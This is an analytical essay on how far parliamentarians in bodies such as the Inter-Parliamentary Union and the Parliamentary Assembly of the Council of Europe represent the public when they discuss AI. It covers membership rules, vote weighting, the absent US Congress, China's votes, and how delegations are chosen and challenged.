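# Whom do parliamentarians represent in international forums on AI?

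## Where do parliamentarians meet to discuss AI, and what would it mean to represent the public there?

Inter-parliamentary assemblies are permanent international bodies made up of members of national parliaments, usually without the power to make binding law. The oldest worldwide assembly, the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), was founded in 1889 and is based in Geneva. Others cover a single region, such as Europe or Southeast Asia. Members debate, vote on resolutions and bring them back to their national parliaments. Since about 2023, members have regularly discussed artificial intelligence in these assemblies, and lawmakers have also begun to discuss it at special conferences, alongside United Nations meetings and in networks they choose to join.

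One argument for involving parliamentarians concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which a few companies build. IPU's *Extreme risks from AI*, the announcement of a webinar in autumn 2026, lists four dangers: cyberattacks, help for non-experts seeking biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and the loss of human control over autonomous systems. The argument is that elected representatives have to help set the limit of acceptable risk, because setting it is a judgement about what a society is willing to accept. This follows only if the politicians who take part represent that society, which the argument does not show.

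### Four kinds of forum

The IPU has the widest membership of the standing assemblies. IPU's *Global legislators call for AI guardrails*, a press release on a conference in late 2025, counted 183 national parliaments and 15 regional bodies. Nauru became the 184th member in October 2026, according to APA-OTS's *Verantwortungsvolle Staatsführung bei 153. IPU-Versammlung im Fokus* (2026), a report from the Austrian parliament. Under Article 3 of IPU's *Statutes* (2025), a parliament may apply if it exists under the laws of a sovereign state, represents that state's population and functions on its territory. An older text of the IPU's statutes names four organs. Each parliament sends a delegation of its members to debate and vote in the Assembly, where larger countries have more votes. A Governing Council sets the programme, an Executive Committee oversees the administration, and a Secretariat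 does the daily work. Standing committees prepare resolutions for the Assembly.

IPU Assembly resolutions do not bind governments or parliaments, but Article 7 of the IPU's published statutes requires each member to submit them within its own parliament, communicate them to its government, encourage their implementation and report the results to the Secretariat. A parliament can still reject a resolution entirely after its delegation has done all this.

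The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) draws its members from the national parliaments of the Council's 46 member states. They form national delegations, but most also join one of the five cross-border political groups PACE lists, so a Spanish socialist can caucus with Danish and Greek colleagues. PACE has the power to elect judges to the European Court of Human Rights, but on AI it can only make recommendations, and the governments decide.

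The Commonwealth Parliamentary Association (CPA) is looser still. Founded in 1911, it links 180 legislatures, including state, provincial and territorial ones, and its members include parliamentary staff as well as parliamentarians. The CPA's *Geneva AI Week reinforces the essential role of Parliaments* describes its work as mostly training and the exchange of good practice.

Regional assemblies have taken up AI too. At a meeting in Vienna in February 2026, the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly (2026), part of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, heard a speech on how AI makes election interference harder to detect. Southeast Asia's counterpart is the ASEAN Inter-Parliamentary Assembly (AIPA), named after the region's association of governments. Its modest aims, according to *The Statutes of the ASEAN Inter-Parliamentary Assembly* (2025), are to study and discuss common problems,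 suggest solutions and express views. Ferdinand Hernandez, an AIPA member and senior deputy speaker of the Philippine House, told reporters in November 2026 that AIPA's resolutions on AI "will be patterned on what transpires in ASEAN", according to Daily Tribune's *Hernandez* (2026). This was one remark in a brief interview, and Hernandez also said he was no technology specialist, but it suggests an even more modest role for AIPA, in which it waits for governments to act and then supports them.

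Special conferences meet once, on one subject. The Parliament of Malaysia, the IPU, the CPA and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) convened the main one on AI in Kuala Lumpur from 28 to 30 November 2025. IPU's *The Role of Parliament in Shaping the Future of Responsible AI* (2025), the concept note for the event, limited each parliament to three people, sent at its own expense. The organisers invited clerks, researchers and heads of IT as well as politicians. In IPU's *Provisional list of participants* (2025), Algeria listed three members of parliament, while Angola listed its parliament's secretary general, its IT director and the head of the careers and salaries department.

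The conference's only product was a non-binding declaration, issued in the name of both parliamentarians and staff. IPU's *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* (2025) opens with "We, more than 200 parliamentarians and staff", from 65 countries. The staff, such as the head of careers and salaries from Angola, were not elected. The IPU's press release mentions that staff and experts attended, but it attributes the declaration to "the MPs" alone.

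Parliamentarians also meet at events held alongside UN meetings. Governments hold the main proceedings, while the IPU or a partner organises a panel of lawmakers. At the 2025 Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN gathering, the IPU organised a session on AI regulation, which Digital Watch's *Open Forum #17 AI Regulation Insights From Parliaments* summarised. These panels produce messages and contacts but take no votes, so the question of what their decisions bind hardly arises.

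Individual lawmakers also join self-selected networks, by choice or invitation, without their parliament sending them. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) describes how the campaign group ControlAI built a coalition of more than 110 British lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a threat to national security. The group has since extended its briefings of lawmakers to Canada and Germany. ControlAI is reporting on its own campaign, but Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* also put the number above 100 and noted that former defence and AI ministers supported the call. Lawmakers sign in a personal capacity, which does not commit their parliament.

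The Parliamentary Group on AI at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) seems to fall between a network and an official body. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs the group, but it describes participants by their expertise and responsibilities in AI and does not mention seats for parliaments. The group began in 2020, before any of the AI resolutions, and was relaunched in 2026.

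### What they have done on AI since 2023

In their declaration, the participants in Kuala Lumpur described their conference as the first of its kind internationally. That is fair if it means a general parliamentary conference about AI alone, but parliamentarians had already discussed AI at other international meetings. In September 2023 P. Wilson, a member of India's upper house, told a summit of parliamentary "committees of the future" in Uruguay that all governments urgently needed a regulatory framework for AI. He spoke on behalf of the Indian delegation, according to The Hindu's *Rajya Sabha MP P. Wilson calls for effective regulatory framework*. The next month, interested delegates opened a debate on AI, democracy and human rights at the IPU Assembly in Angola, according to a paper on the website of Folketinget, the Danish parliament.

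That debate led to the IPU's main text on AI, *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy* (2024). A resolution on autonomous weapons and AI had preceded it in March 2024. Michelle Rempel Garner of Canada and Neema Lugangira of Tanzania prepared the draft as rapporteurs. After delegations had proposed amendments, the Standing Committee on Democracy and Human Rights submitted the text to the Assembly in Geneva on 16 October 2024. The Assembly adopted the resolution unanimously, according to IPU's *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026), a later motion of the same committee. Among members as varied as the IPU's, unanimity can mean either real agreement or wording vague enough for everyone to accept.

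The Kuala Lumpur declaration followed thirteen months later and went further on one point. Its signatories wanted governments and companies to agree quickly on how to keep AI safe and on "red lines" that it must never cross. They did not name any red lines, and the 13 recommendations do not mention them. Most of the recommendations concern what a parliament can do at home, such as assessing its readiness, training its members, holding inquiries into gender bias, scrutinising the national AI strategy and using AI well in its own offices. The participants asked parliaments for a progress update by 1 June 2026 and the organisers for a status report by 1 August.

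In April 2026 the IPU met in Istanbul, where the committee on democracy and human rights adopted its motion. The motion, which was not a resolution of the Assembly, called on parliaments to carry out the Kuala Lumpur recommendations, name people for exchanges on AI policy, engage in UN processes and give members access to independent expertise. The accompanying debate shows more about how delegates see their job. *PAB 152. Genel Kurulu'nda "Yapay Zeka Konusunda Parlamenter Yetkinin Uygulanması" oturumu yapıldı* (Aydın, 2026) reported that Rempel Garner complained that industry leaders largely controlled the debate on regulation. Margareta Cederfelt of Sweden said that the people expect their representatives to act. Miki Yamada of Japan recalled that Japan had launched the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of international talks on rules for advanced AI, and that 66 countries and regions had joined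 its group of friends. Cederfelt appealed to the public and Yamada to a government programme, but that doesn't settle which of them was closer to voters at home, since Japanese voters may well like the Hiroshima process.

Geneva hosted three UN-linked meetings in the same week of July 2026: the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the AI for Good summit, and a forum of the World Summit on the Information Society. The IPU, the CPA and UNDP held parliamentary sessions at each. Lawmakers compared their work at home, including a set of legal instruments in Jordan and a proposal for a parliamentary AI committee in Romania. The IPU (2026) reports that speakers also warned that many parliaments, especially in the Global South, lack the technical advice to keep up. Holding these sessions does not mean that any of this reached the government negotiators.

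AI was a side subject at the next IPU Assembly, held in Arusha, Tanzania, from 5 to 9 October 2026. About 700 parliamentarians from more than 130 countries attended. They adopted resolutions on the rights of people with disabilities and on a climate disaster in the Himalayas, and their closing declaration asked parliaments, among much else, to engage more with technologies such as AI. The committee on peace and security had a sharper discussion, about weapons. The South African member Doris Mpapane called for a legally binding international framework on military AI, as The Citizen's *SA calls for global treaty to regulate military AI and autonomous weapons* reported. Marwan Al Muhairi of the United Arab Emirates called for unified international standards and pointed to the country's own regulatory efforts, according to *FNC participates in IPU meetings on peace, security, science, technology*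 (2026) from WAM, the Emirati state news agency.

The webinar on extreme risks is the parliamentary event that comes closest to being about frontier AI. Milton Dick, the speaker of Australia's House of Representatives and the IPU's new president, was scheduled to open it. The seven listed speakers included Lori Trahan, a member of the US House who co-sponsored a bill on oversight of advanced AI, and Brando Benifei, who steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament. Two others came from AI policy organisations, and one was a former legislator. The case for elected representatives is strongest on this subject, but the forum was an online panel of individual speakers, without delegations or a vote. Another parliamentary session, on shaping the future of AI, is due at a UN youth meeting in Heidelberg on 8 December 2026, according to IPU's *Artificial intelligence*.

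### Two steps from the voter

Voters elect a parliament, but they don't choose the few members who go to the IPU as its delegation. The IPU's statutes let each member parliament organise its participation as it likes, so the speaker, the party groups or the whole house, by a vote, might choose the delegation.

A parliament's choice of delegates can preserve or undo the choice voters made in electing it. Austria sent five people to Arusha: Doris Bures, one of the presiding officers of the lower house, and one member each from the Freedom Party, the People's Party, the liberal NEOS and the Greens. They represented a fair range of Austrian politics. Under the Kuala Lumpur limit of three people, Austria would have had to leave parties out, and if it had sent three officials, it would have left out every party.

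In a self-selected network, nobody chooses the members on the parliament's behalf; lawmakers volunteer or the organiser invites them. Such a network may be more expert or more committed than any official delegation, but an observer can learn from its membership which lawmakers care about AI, not what the chamber as a whole would say.

### What counts as representing someone

Political scientists' vocabulary for representation comes largely from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). Pitkin argued that theorists who seemed to disagree about representation were often each looking at one part of it.

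Authorisation means being given the right to act for others. On the view that Pitkin traced to Thomas Hobbes, authorisation alone makes someone a representative, whatever he or she then does. On the accountability view, a representative is someone who must later answer to the people represented, and whom they can reward or dismiss. Pitkin called both views formalistic, because they concern what happens before and after the representative acts but not what the representative does.

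In descriptive representation, an assembly represents a people if it resembles them in characteristics such as sex, age, region, class or party. Much of the argument is about which characteristics are relevant. Pitkin's reservation was that likeness depends on what representatives are, not what they do, and nobody can hold a delegate to account for a trait such as age.

Substantive representation concerns how representatives act. Pitkin defined it as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". Both requirements matter, but interest and responsiveness can diverge, since people may want something that harms them or have no view on a technical question. Pitkin argued that representatives must use judgement but should not be persistently at odds with what the represented want, unless they have a good reason based on the interest of the represented and can explain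 it to them.

How much judgement a delegate may use depends on the mandate. Under a free mandate, representatives speak and vote as they think right, and nobody can give them binding instructions. Article 38 of Germany's constitution, for example, makes members of the Bundestag answerable only to their conscience. A diplomat, by contrast, must vote as the foreign ministry directs. If parliamentarians add anything to a meeting that diplomats already attend, it must come largely from this difference. But a free mandate only gives delegates legal permission to act independently, and one who hopes for a ministerial post may never do so.

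In most parliamentary systems, the government holds office because a majority in parliament supports it. A delegate from that majority who repeats the government's line may be doing what her voters elected her to do, so her agreement with the ministry is weak evidence of whom she represents. Her votes are better evidence when the ministry and the public want different things.

Ilse Varga is an imaginary delegate, a 61-year-old former tax lawyer from a governing party. Her parliament elects her to its IPU delegation by the proper procedure. The Assembly votes on a clause asking governments for a treaty to limit frontier AI. Two thirds of people in her country favour such a treaty, but the foreign ministry opposes it because it hopes to attract data centres. Varga votes for the clause. She has authorisation, and in substance she has acted as most people wished. She does badly on likeness, since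 most of her compatriots are younger and very few are tax lawyers. She fails outright on accountability if she files no report, no record of the vote appears at home and no journalist asks about it.

Some delegations do report back. After the Kuala Lumpur conference, the Parliament of Kenya's delegation produced a *Report of the Proceedings of the Artificial Intelligence Conference*, and the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, published its *Report into the Role of Parliament in Shaping the Future*. Such accounts are useful, but Varga's voters would need to know specifically how she voted and why.

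The gap matters more if Varga votes the other way, siding with the ministry because she sincerely believes that a treaty would shut her country out of a technology it needs. By Pitkin's standard, that could still be representation, provided she explains her vote to the people who disagree. With no report and no question, she never explains it, and nobody can tell whether she used her considered judgement or simply obeyed.

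Suppose a younger colleague, a 29-year-old former nurse on the opposition benches, signs a public letter in favour of the treaty at a campaign group's invitation. No parliament sent him, so he has no authority to speak for the chamber. But he is closer to the average citizen than Varga in age and occupation, and he takes the majority's side. Because his name is on the letter, his voters, unlike Varga's, can find out what he did and vote him out for it.

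## Which parliaments have a seat, and how much does each vote count?

People in Varga's country did at least elect the parliament that sent her. The IPU does not require its member parliaments to be freely elected, so some of its delegates come from parliaments that were not. The number of people each vote represents also varies greatly. A country of 12,000 inhabitants has 10 votes in the IPU Assembly, while India has 23.

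### A lawful parliament, elected or not

Admission depends mainly on the three conditions in Article 3 of the IPU's *Statutes and Rules* (2025), which concern a parliament's legal basis, population and territory. The Executive Committee checks each application against the article and advises the Governing Council, which decides. The conditions do not include competitive elections, a secret ballot or more than one party.

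A strict Council could probably find grounds to ask for more. Members must adhere to the IPU's principles, which include human rights and the "solid establishment of representative institutions", and one could argue that an unelected body does not represent a population at all. In practice the Council has not been strict. In October 2025 the IPU (2025) welcomed Brunei's Legislative Council, whose members the sultan appoints, as its 183rd member and the last national parliament in Asia to join.

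The Council of Europe, whose member states' parliaments make up PACE, has stricter terms. Under Article 3 of its Statute, every member state must accept the rule of law and secure human rights and fundamental freedoms for everyone in its jurisdiction. Since the 1990s, new members have also had to commit to the European Convention on Human Rights, whose first protocol requires free elections by secret ballot. The member governments can expel a state for serious violations, as they did with Russia in March 2022. Russia's parliament therefore has no delegation in PACE, but it has 20 votes in the IPU. Belarus, which the Council of Europe never admitted, has 12 IPU votes.

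The European conditions also have limits, because they constrain a state most when it applies to join, and expulsion is very rare. Azerbaijan joined in 2001 and is still a member, though few outside observers consider its elections free.

### When a parliament stops working

The IPU does look at elections in one situation, when a member parliament has ceased to function. The Governing Council can then suspend that parliament, or let another group take part without a vote as the country's "legitimate interlocutor". The IPU's *Results of the proceedings* (2026), the record of the April 2026 Assembly in Istanbul, covers about twenty parliaments in some kind of trouble, and the Council did not treat them all alike.

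Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, before the newly elected parliament could be sworn in. Members of that parliament formed a committee, which the IPU has dealt with ever since. The country has recently held elections under military rule, but the Council decided in April 2026 to keep dealing with the committee until "more legitimate elections can take place". The committee has non-voting status, as do elected members of Afghanistan's last parliament before the Taliban.

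The IPU took the opposite approach with Niger. It suspended Niger's membership in April 2025 because the country had no functioning legislature, then readmitted it that October because of a new consultative council (IPU, 2025). A conference convened by the military authorities had proposed the council, and no national election is due before 2030. Niger's rulers therefore regained the seat without an election, although holding one was not enough for Myanmar's rulers to regain theirs. No rule in the statutes would produce both results, but part of the explanation may be that Myanmar had a rival, elected claimant.

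Some members do not meet the three conditions in Article 3. Kuwait's emir dissolved the parliament and took over its legislative powers for up to four years. Kuwait remains an ordinary member because the parliament's administration still works and pays the annual contribution. Because of the war, Yemen's parliament does not function on Yemeni territory, but its delegation cast 13 votes in Istanbul.

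Far more members have lost their votes over unpaid contributions than over elections. A parliament that owes two full years of contributions normally cannot vote, and after three years the Council may suspend all its rights. IPU's *Members* lists nine parliaments in that position, among them El Salvador, Haiti, Honduras, Saint Lucia and Vanuatu. Saint Lucia currently has no rights in the IPU even though it holds competitive elections, while North Korea's Supreme People's Assembly is listed as a member without any restriction. The Council does make exceptions for arrears. It postponed a decision on Venezuela, which was about 11 years behind, because members were still discussing whether to recognise its newest National Assembly.

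### Ten votes each, and up to thirteen more

Article 15 gives every member parliament at least 10 votes in the Assembly, or 8 if it has sent only men or only women to two sessions in a row. It then adds votes by population: none for countries with fewer than a million inhabitants, 1 for up to 5 million, 2 for up to 10, 3 for up to 20, 4 for up to 30, 5 for up to 40, 6 for up to 50, 7 for up to 60, 8 for up to 80, 9 for up to 100, 10 for up to 150, 11 for up to 200, 12 for up to 300, and 13 above that, for a maximum of 23 votes.

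The population and vote figures below come from IPU's *Provisional table showing the allocation of votes at the 150th Assembly* (2025).

| Country | Inhabitants (millions) | Votes | Votes per million inhabitants |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,438.07 | 10 + 13 = 23 | 0.016 |
| China | 1,422.58 | 10 + 13 = 23 | 0.016 |
| Germany | 84.55 | 10 + 9 = 19 | 0.22 |
| Denmark | 5.95 | 10 + 2 = 12 | 2.0 |
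| Liechtenstein | 0.04 | 10 + 0 = 10 | about 250 |

Per inhabitant, Denmark has about 126 times India's voting weight, and Liechtenstein has roughly 15,000 times. The ratio is even higher for the newest member, Nauru (now officially Naoero), which has a population of 12,000 according to BGIPU (2026), the British parliament's IPU group. Nauru has one vote for every 1,200 people, compared with one for every 62.5 million in India.

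Such gaps are hard to avoid when an assembly tries to treat both states and persons as equals. Countries differ so much in size that making votes more equal between persons makes them less equal between states. If every state had the same number of votes, Liechtenstein's 40,000 people would count for as much as India's 1.4 billion. With one vote per million people, India would have 1,438 votes and Liechtenstein a twenty-fifth of a vote, which would give it effectively no say.

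The IPU's scale is much closer to equality of states. The 181 members in the 2025 table have 2,421 votes between them, of which 1,810 come from the ten that every member gets. Only the remaining quarter depend on population. India and China have more than a third of the world's people but 46 votes, or about 2%. The 27 members with under a million inhabitants have 9.3 million people between them, about as many as Austria, but they are entitled to 270 votes and Austria to 12.

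The 107 least populous members in the table together hold just over half of the votes, so they could carry a motion, though only about 500 million people live in them, roughly 6% of the world's population. They are unlikely to vote as a bloc, because they have little in common apart from their size and some have lost their votes over arrears. But a majority in the Assembly is not in itself evidence of what most people want, even if every delegate votes as her own public would.

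Whether this is a defect depends on what the IPU claims to be. Article 1 defines it as the organisation "of the Parliaments of sovereign States", and in a union of parliaments each would naturally count for about the same. A small country also has as much to lose from a dangerous technology as a large one, and fewer other ways to be heard. On its membership page, the IPU makes the wider claim that its members represent the overwhelming majority of the world's 8 billion people. That may fairly describe who has a delegation, but it would be badly misleading as a description of whose votes decide the outcome.

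### Votes that nobody casts

The table shows the maximum number of votes each parliament may cast. Only delegates who are present in person can vote, and each can cast at most 10 votes, so large countries need several delegates present to cast all their votes, while a small one needs only one. India is not listed among the delegations that came to Istanbul in April 2026, so the most populous country cast no votes in the two roll calls there. Indonesia cast 10 of its 22 votes, the most one delegate can cast. Liechtenstein cast all 10 of its votes. In each roll call the delegations cast 1,370 votes, counting abstentions, a little over half of what the full membership would have had.

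Each parliament has three members in the IPU's Governing Council regardless of its country's population, so China has as many as Monaco. The Council decides on membership and elects the IPU's president and secretary general.

The weights have also made little difference to decisions on AI so far. Under Article 16, the Assembly holds a roll call only if somebody opposes a decision, and it adopted its 2024 resolution on AI and democracy unanimously. The weights would start to matter if delegates wanted something that some parliaments would resist, such as the treaty clause in Varga's case.

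### An empty American seat

Most of the companies that build frontier AI are American, and the US Congress is not a member of the IPU. Members of Congress attended the IPU's founding conference in Paris in 1889, and a 1935 law authorised American participation. In October 1998 Congress passed a law ending that participation unless the secretary of state could certify that the annual American contribution would not exceed $500,000. According to a note in the U.S. Code's *Title 22*, the secretary never certified this, and the 1935 law lapsed on 1 October 1999.

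The condition in the law was about cost, but Ted Bromund, then at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, later objected to returning because of who the other members were. In *Why the United States Should Not Join the Inter-Parliamentary Union*, Bromund (2009) recalled that the founders had wanted regular contact between parliamentarians from established democracies, and treated the IPU's undemocratic members as a reason to stay out. The appeal to the founders is weaker than it looks, since in 1889 women could not vote in national elections in any of the founding countries, but Bromund's objection to the present membership does not depend on it.

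Others have tried to bring Congress back. In January 2021, BGIPU chair Harriett Baldwin wrote to the leaders of both chambers to support a return, and recalled how active Congress had been in the IPU during the Cold War. On 21 December 2022, less than two weeks before that Congress ended, a House member introduced a bill to rejoin. The bill went to the Foreign Affairs Committee and passed neither chamber, according to The Lobby News' *United States Inter-Parliamentary Union Participation Act*.

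The United States still seems to be outside the IPU. It is missing from the April 2026 list of members, and the Governing Council noted at the time that it had received no new requests for membership. Only Nauru's parliament joined at the next Assembly, in October.

Based on its population, the United States would have 23 votes, about 1% of the total, so its absence hardly affects the outcome of a vote. Its absence matters more after the vote, because nobody has a duty to put the IPU's resolutions before Congress, the legislature with the most direct power over the leading AI companies. Individual members of Congress can still take part in IPU events, as Lori Trahan was due to do in its webinar on extreme risks, but without a delegation or a vote.

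In a federal state, only the federal parliament may apply for membership. California's legislature is therefore ineligible, although the state is home to several of the leading companies and has its own frontier AI law. The European Parliament, which negotiated and passed the EU's AI Act together with the member governments, is an associate member. It can attend and speak but not vote, because Article 15 gives votes only to national parliaments.

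### China's 23 votes

China, the other main home of frontier AI, is a full and active member through its National People's Congress (NPC). Chinese voters elect the NPC indirectly. A resident of Wuhan, for example, can vote for the people's congress of her urban district. The district congresses elect the city's congress, and the city congresses elect Hubei's provincial congress, which elects the province's deputies to the NPC. The army, Hong Kong and Macau choose their deputies under separate rules. The NPC has nearly 3,000 deputies, who serve for five years.

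The electoral law requires more candidates than seats at each stage, but the Communist Party manages the nominations, and no other party may compete with it for power. In Pitkin's terms, the deputies have formal authorisation through a long chain of votes. They have almost no accountability to the public, because the woman in Wuhan cannot remove the people at the top of the chain or replace the party that selected them.

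In Istanbul the Chinese delegation split its 23 votes. On a proposal to debate Iran's attacks on Gulf states, it cast 8 votes against and abstained with 15. On a broader proposal about ceasefires, it cast 15 in favour and abstained with 8. Article 15 permits this so that a delegation can express "the diverse views of its members". But a country could also split its votes to oppose a text mildly, so the split doesn't show that the Chinese delegates openly disagreed.

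The NPC also gives the IPU money. BGIPU (2026) reported in August that the secretary general of the NPC's Standing Committee had signed a donation agreement with the IPU. The US Congress, by contrast, left the organisation over the size of its contribution.

### Should undemocratic parliaments belong?

Many other IPU members are also authoritarian states. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, placed 60 of 167 countries and territories in the lowest class of its Democracy Index for 2024, authoritarian regimes. All of them except Eritrea and Sudan are on the IPU's membership list of April 2026, where they account for 58 of 183 members, or nearly a third. However, the index rates whole political systems, not parliaments, and the 58 include Afghanistan and Myanmar, where the IPU deals with elected members whom the present rulers ousted. The 58 also exclude the 36 countries classed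 as "hybrid" regimes, many of which hold elections that are neither free nor fair.

The IPU defends universal membership largely on the grounds of reach. Its report for 2025, IPU's *Impact*, described the organisation as closer than ever to uniting all 44,000 of the world's parliamentarians. An organisation that admitted only democracies would bring together people who already agree on a good deal, and an agreement on frontier AI among them would leave out China.

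The Istanbul Assembly offers some support for the value of talking to everyone. Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates wanted an emergency debate condemning Iran's attacks on its neighbours. Iran wanted one condemning the United States and Israel for attacking Iran. Qatar and nine other countries proposed a general debate on preserving ceasefires, and Iran withdrew its proposal to support theirs. The proposal from Bahrain and the Emirates then failed, by 203 votes to 415 with 752 abstentions, and Qatar's passed by 1,316 to 3. The Emirates voted for it and Bahrain abstained. Countries that had just been in armed conflict therefore settled on a common subject, though there was no blame in its title. Neither the United States nor Israel had a delegation there.

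A second argument for openness is that membership gives the IPU some influence over how a parliament develops. The IPU justified Niger's return as "constructive engagement", meant to help make a future parliament representative of the whole society. Gabon and Chad have completed their transitions, and the IPU had supported Gabon with workshops on its new constitution. It is hard to know whether this made much difference, since Gabon's rulers might have held elections anyway. South Sudan has had a transitional parliament since 2016 and has repeatedly postponed its elections, and its IPU membership has had no obvious effect.

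The work of the IPU's committee on the human rights of parliamentarians is better evidence. It takes up the cases of members whom their own authorities have jailed, threatened or otherwise mistreated. Of the cases it closed in 2025, 96% ended successfully, which the committee attributed to cooperation from national authorities. That percentage overstates the committee's success, because a case is more likely to be closed once it has been solved, and more than a third of the committee's cases are over five years old. Still, national authorities do cooperate, and their cooperation is easier to obtain when their parliament sends delegates to the IPU twice a year. The IPU has not managed to re-establish contact in Eritrea, which is not a member. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a government that refuses all contact would be unlikely to join in the first place.

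However, Viet Nam's 20 votes, cast by delegates from a one-party state, count as much as Japan's 20, and the total doesn't show which votes came from people who had to win a contested election. The problem is greater when the Assembly decides by consensus, because the text has to be tolerable to every delegation present. Delegations do speak up when they object. In April 2026, Iran and Russia opposed a resolution on peace after conflicts, and China recorded a reservation. The unanimity on AI in 2024 therefore suggests that no delegation present saw the resolution as a serious threat to its own government's use of the technology, even though the text was about democracy, human rights and the rule of law.

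Most of the arguments for universal membership support letting every parliament attend, but they are much weaker as arguments for giving every parliament a vote. The IPU already lets delegates from Afghanistan and Myanmar attend and speak without voting. It uses that status for elected politicians who have lost their parliament, and has not imposed it on parliaments that were never freely elected. Doing so would make the Assembly's votes a better guide to public opinion in the countries that could still vote. It might also drive out the NPC, and without the NPC or Congress, the Assembly would have no delegates from the two countries whose companies build most frontier AI.

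## Who chooses the delegates, and who can remove them?

Under Article 6.2 of the IPU statutes, each parliament has a "sovereign right" to organise its own participation, but Article 10 sets a few limits on the size of a delegation and on the sex and age of its members.

A country with fewer than 100 million inhabitants may send up to eight members of parliament to an Assembly, and a larger country up to ten. The parliament may add one more if at least one delegate is under 40, the delegation includes both sexes, and the parliament is not in arrears. A parliament that sends an all-male or all-female delegation to two Assemblies in a row loses one seat and two votes. Denmark, for example, can send nine people if it meets the conditions for the extra seat, but only seven after two all-male delegations.

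The IPU (2025) put amendments to its Assembly in Tashkent in April 2025, and their wording is now in the statutes. They make overall parity between women and men the organisation's "ultimate goal". Parliaments must also strive to include young members, members with disabilities and members who represent vulnerable groups. "Strive" is a weak requirement, and the statutes already used it for equal numbers of men and women. Parliaments face no penalty for leaving these groups out, and the only reward for including them is an extra place for a member under 40.

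Article 10 does not mention political parties. Austria chose to send members of five parties to Arusha. Another parliament could fill all eight places from the governing party and keep every seat and vote, as long as one of the eight was a woman. The members most likely to disagree with their government might then be absent from a debate on a treaty to limit frontier AI.

Under the statutes, the head of each delegation should report to the national parliament as soon as possible after an Assembly, in line with national law, and send a copy to the IPU's secretary general. This provides a form of accountability to the body that chose the delegates, but voters see the report only if the parliament publishes it.

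### Fair shares for parties and for women

PACE is much stricter. Its delegates hold their seats for one yearly session at a time. They become members only after the Assembly ratifies their credentials, the formal proof that their parliament appointed them properly. *Restructuring and streamlining of the Assembly's Rules of Procedure* sets out a restructured rulebook that takes effect in January 2027. The new rulebook renumbers everything, but the PACE resolution adopting it (2026) was not meant to change much of substance.

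Each delegation should give "a fair representation" to the parties in its parliament, as far as its size allows, and the parliament has to explain how it shared out the seats. The Assembly has never taken "fair" to mean proportional. *Fair representation of the political parties or groups of national parliaments* (Kox, 2011) set out the principles the Assembly still applies. The main political currents must be present, including the opposition, but the Assembly should not get involved in the detailed arithmetic, because parliaments appoint delegates in very different ways. In some, each party names its own delegates in proportion to its size. In others, the parties agree on a joint list, or the speaker decides after consulting them.

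Albania shows how much discretion this leaves. In 2010 the main governing party had about 48% of the seats in parliament and the main opposition party about 46%. The governing party held four of the delegation's eight places. The main opposition party held one, as a substitute, who stands in when a full member is away. Two places were empty. The Assembly's rules committee accepted the delegation because Albania had reserved the empty places for the opposition, and because giving a full seat to a smaller opposition group made the delegation more varied.

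The Assembly's rules set quotas by sex for each delegation. Under the version in force until January 2027, quoted in Tiblom's *Modification of various provisions of the Assembly's Rules of Procedure* (2025), each delegation must have women and men among its representatives, the members with full seats. As long as women are under-represented in the Assembly, a delegation must also include at least the same percentage of women as its parliament, or a fixed minimum number if that is higher. Read literally, the second requirement may already have lapsed, since Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe reaches parity for first time* reported equal numbers of women and men in April 2026. From January 2027, under PACE's *Modification of various provisions of the Assembly's Rules of Procedure* (2025), every delegation needs at least 40% of each sex, both overall and among its representatives,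 with looser requirements for the smallest delegations.

### How a challenge works

Parliaments send their delegates' names at least a week before the session opens in January. Each delegate signs a statement accepting the aims of the Council of Europe and the Assembly's code of conduct. The Assembly's staff check the papers and often resolve problems before anyone raises them in the chamber.

On the opening day, ten members present, from at least five national delegations, can challenge credentials on procedural grounds. They can argue that the appointment broke the Council's Statute, that parties or sexes are not fairly represented, or that a signed statement is missing.

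A challenge on substantive grounds applies to the whole delegation. It requires thirty members from at least five delegations, or a report from the committee that monitors whether states keep their commitments. The challengers have to argue that the country has seriously violated the Council's basic principles, or that it persistently fails to honour its obligations and does not cooperate with the Assembly's monitoring. Much of this is conduct by governments, so a successful challenge also removes opposition members for actions they may have spent years opposing.

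A committee then reports, within 24 hours if possible. Meanwhile, the challenged delegates sit and vote as usual, except on their own credentials. If the rules committee finds a procedural challenge unfounded, the president can read out its opinion without a debate. Otherwise, the Assembly ratifies the credentials, refuses them, or ratifies them but withdraws some of the delegation's rights. Members can reopen the matter on substantive grounds later in the year, but only with fifty signatures from at least two political groups and five delegations, or another report from the monitoring committee.

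### Six challenges over women's seats

In January 2020 members challenged six delegations at once for having too few women. PACE's *Challenge on procedural grounds of the still unratified credentials* (2020) gives the numbers. The last column of the table adds the minimum number of women required in a delegation of each size from January 2027, according to Tiblom.

| Delegation | Women in parliament | Women in delegation, 2020 | Minimum from 2027 |
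|---|---|---|---|
| North Macedonia | 39% | 2 of 6 | 2 |
| Poland | 29% (lower house) | 4 of 24 | 10 |
| Portugal | 40% | 5 of 14 | 6 |
| San Marino | 32% | 1 of 4 | 1 |
| Sweden | 46% | 5 of 12 | 5 |
| Switzerland | 42% (lower house) | 2 of 12 | 5 |

All six delegations had a smaller share of women than their parliaments, which the rules at the time prohibited. The challenges to them still failed, because the separate rule on challenges covered only delegations with no woman in a full seat, and each of the six had at least one. The committee admitted that one could call this condition unsatisfactory and asked for a mandate to review it. The following year the Assembly adopted the stricter text that Tiblom quotes, and delegations that breach it can now be challenged.

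The committee was also reasonably worried about fairness, because matching the parliament's own percentage is hardest for parliaments that have elected many women. Sweden had the highest share of women of the six delegations and was still in breach. The 40% rule avoids this problem. The Swedish delegation of 2020 would pass, as would those of North Macedonia and San Marino, while Poland would need six more women.

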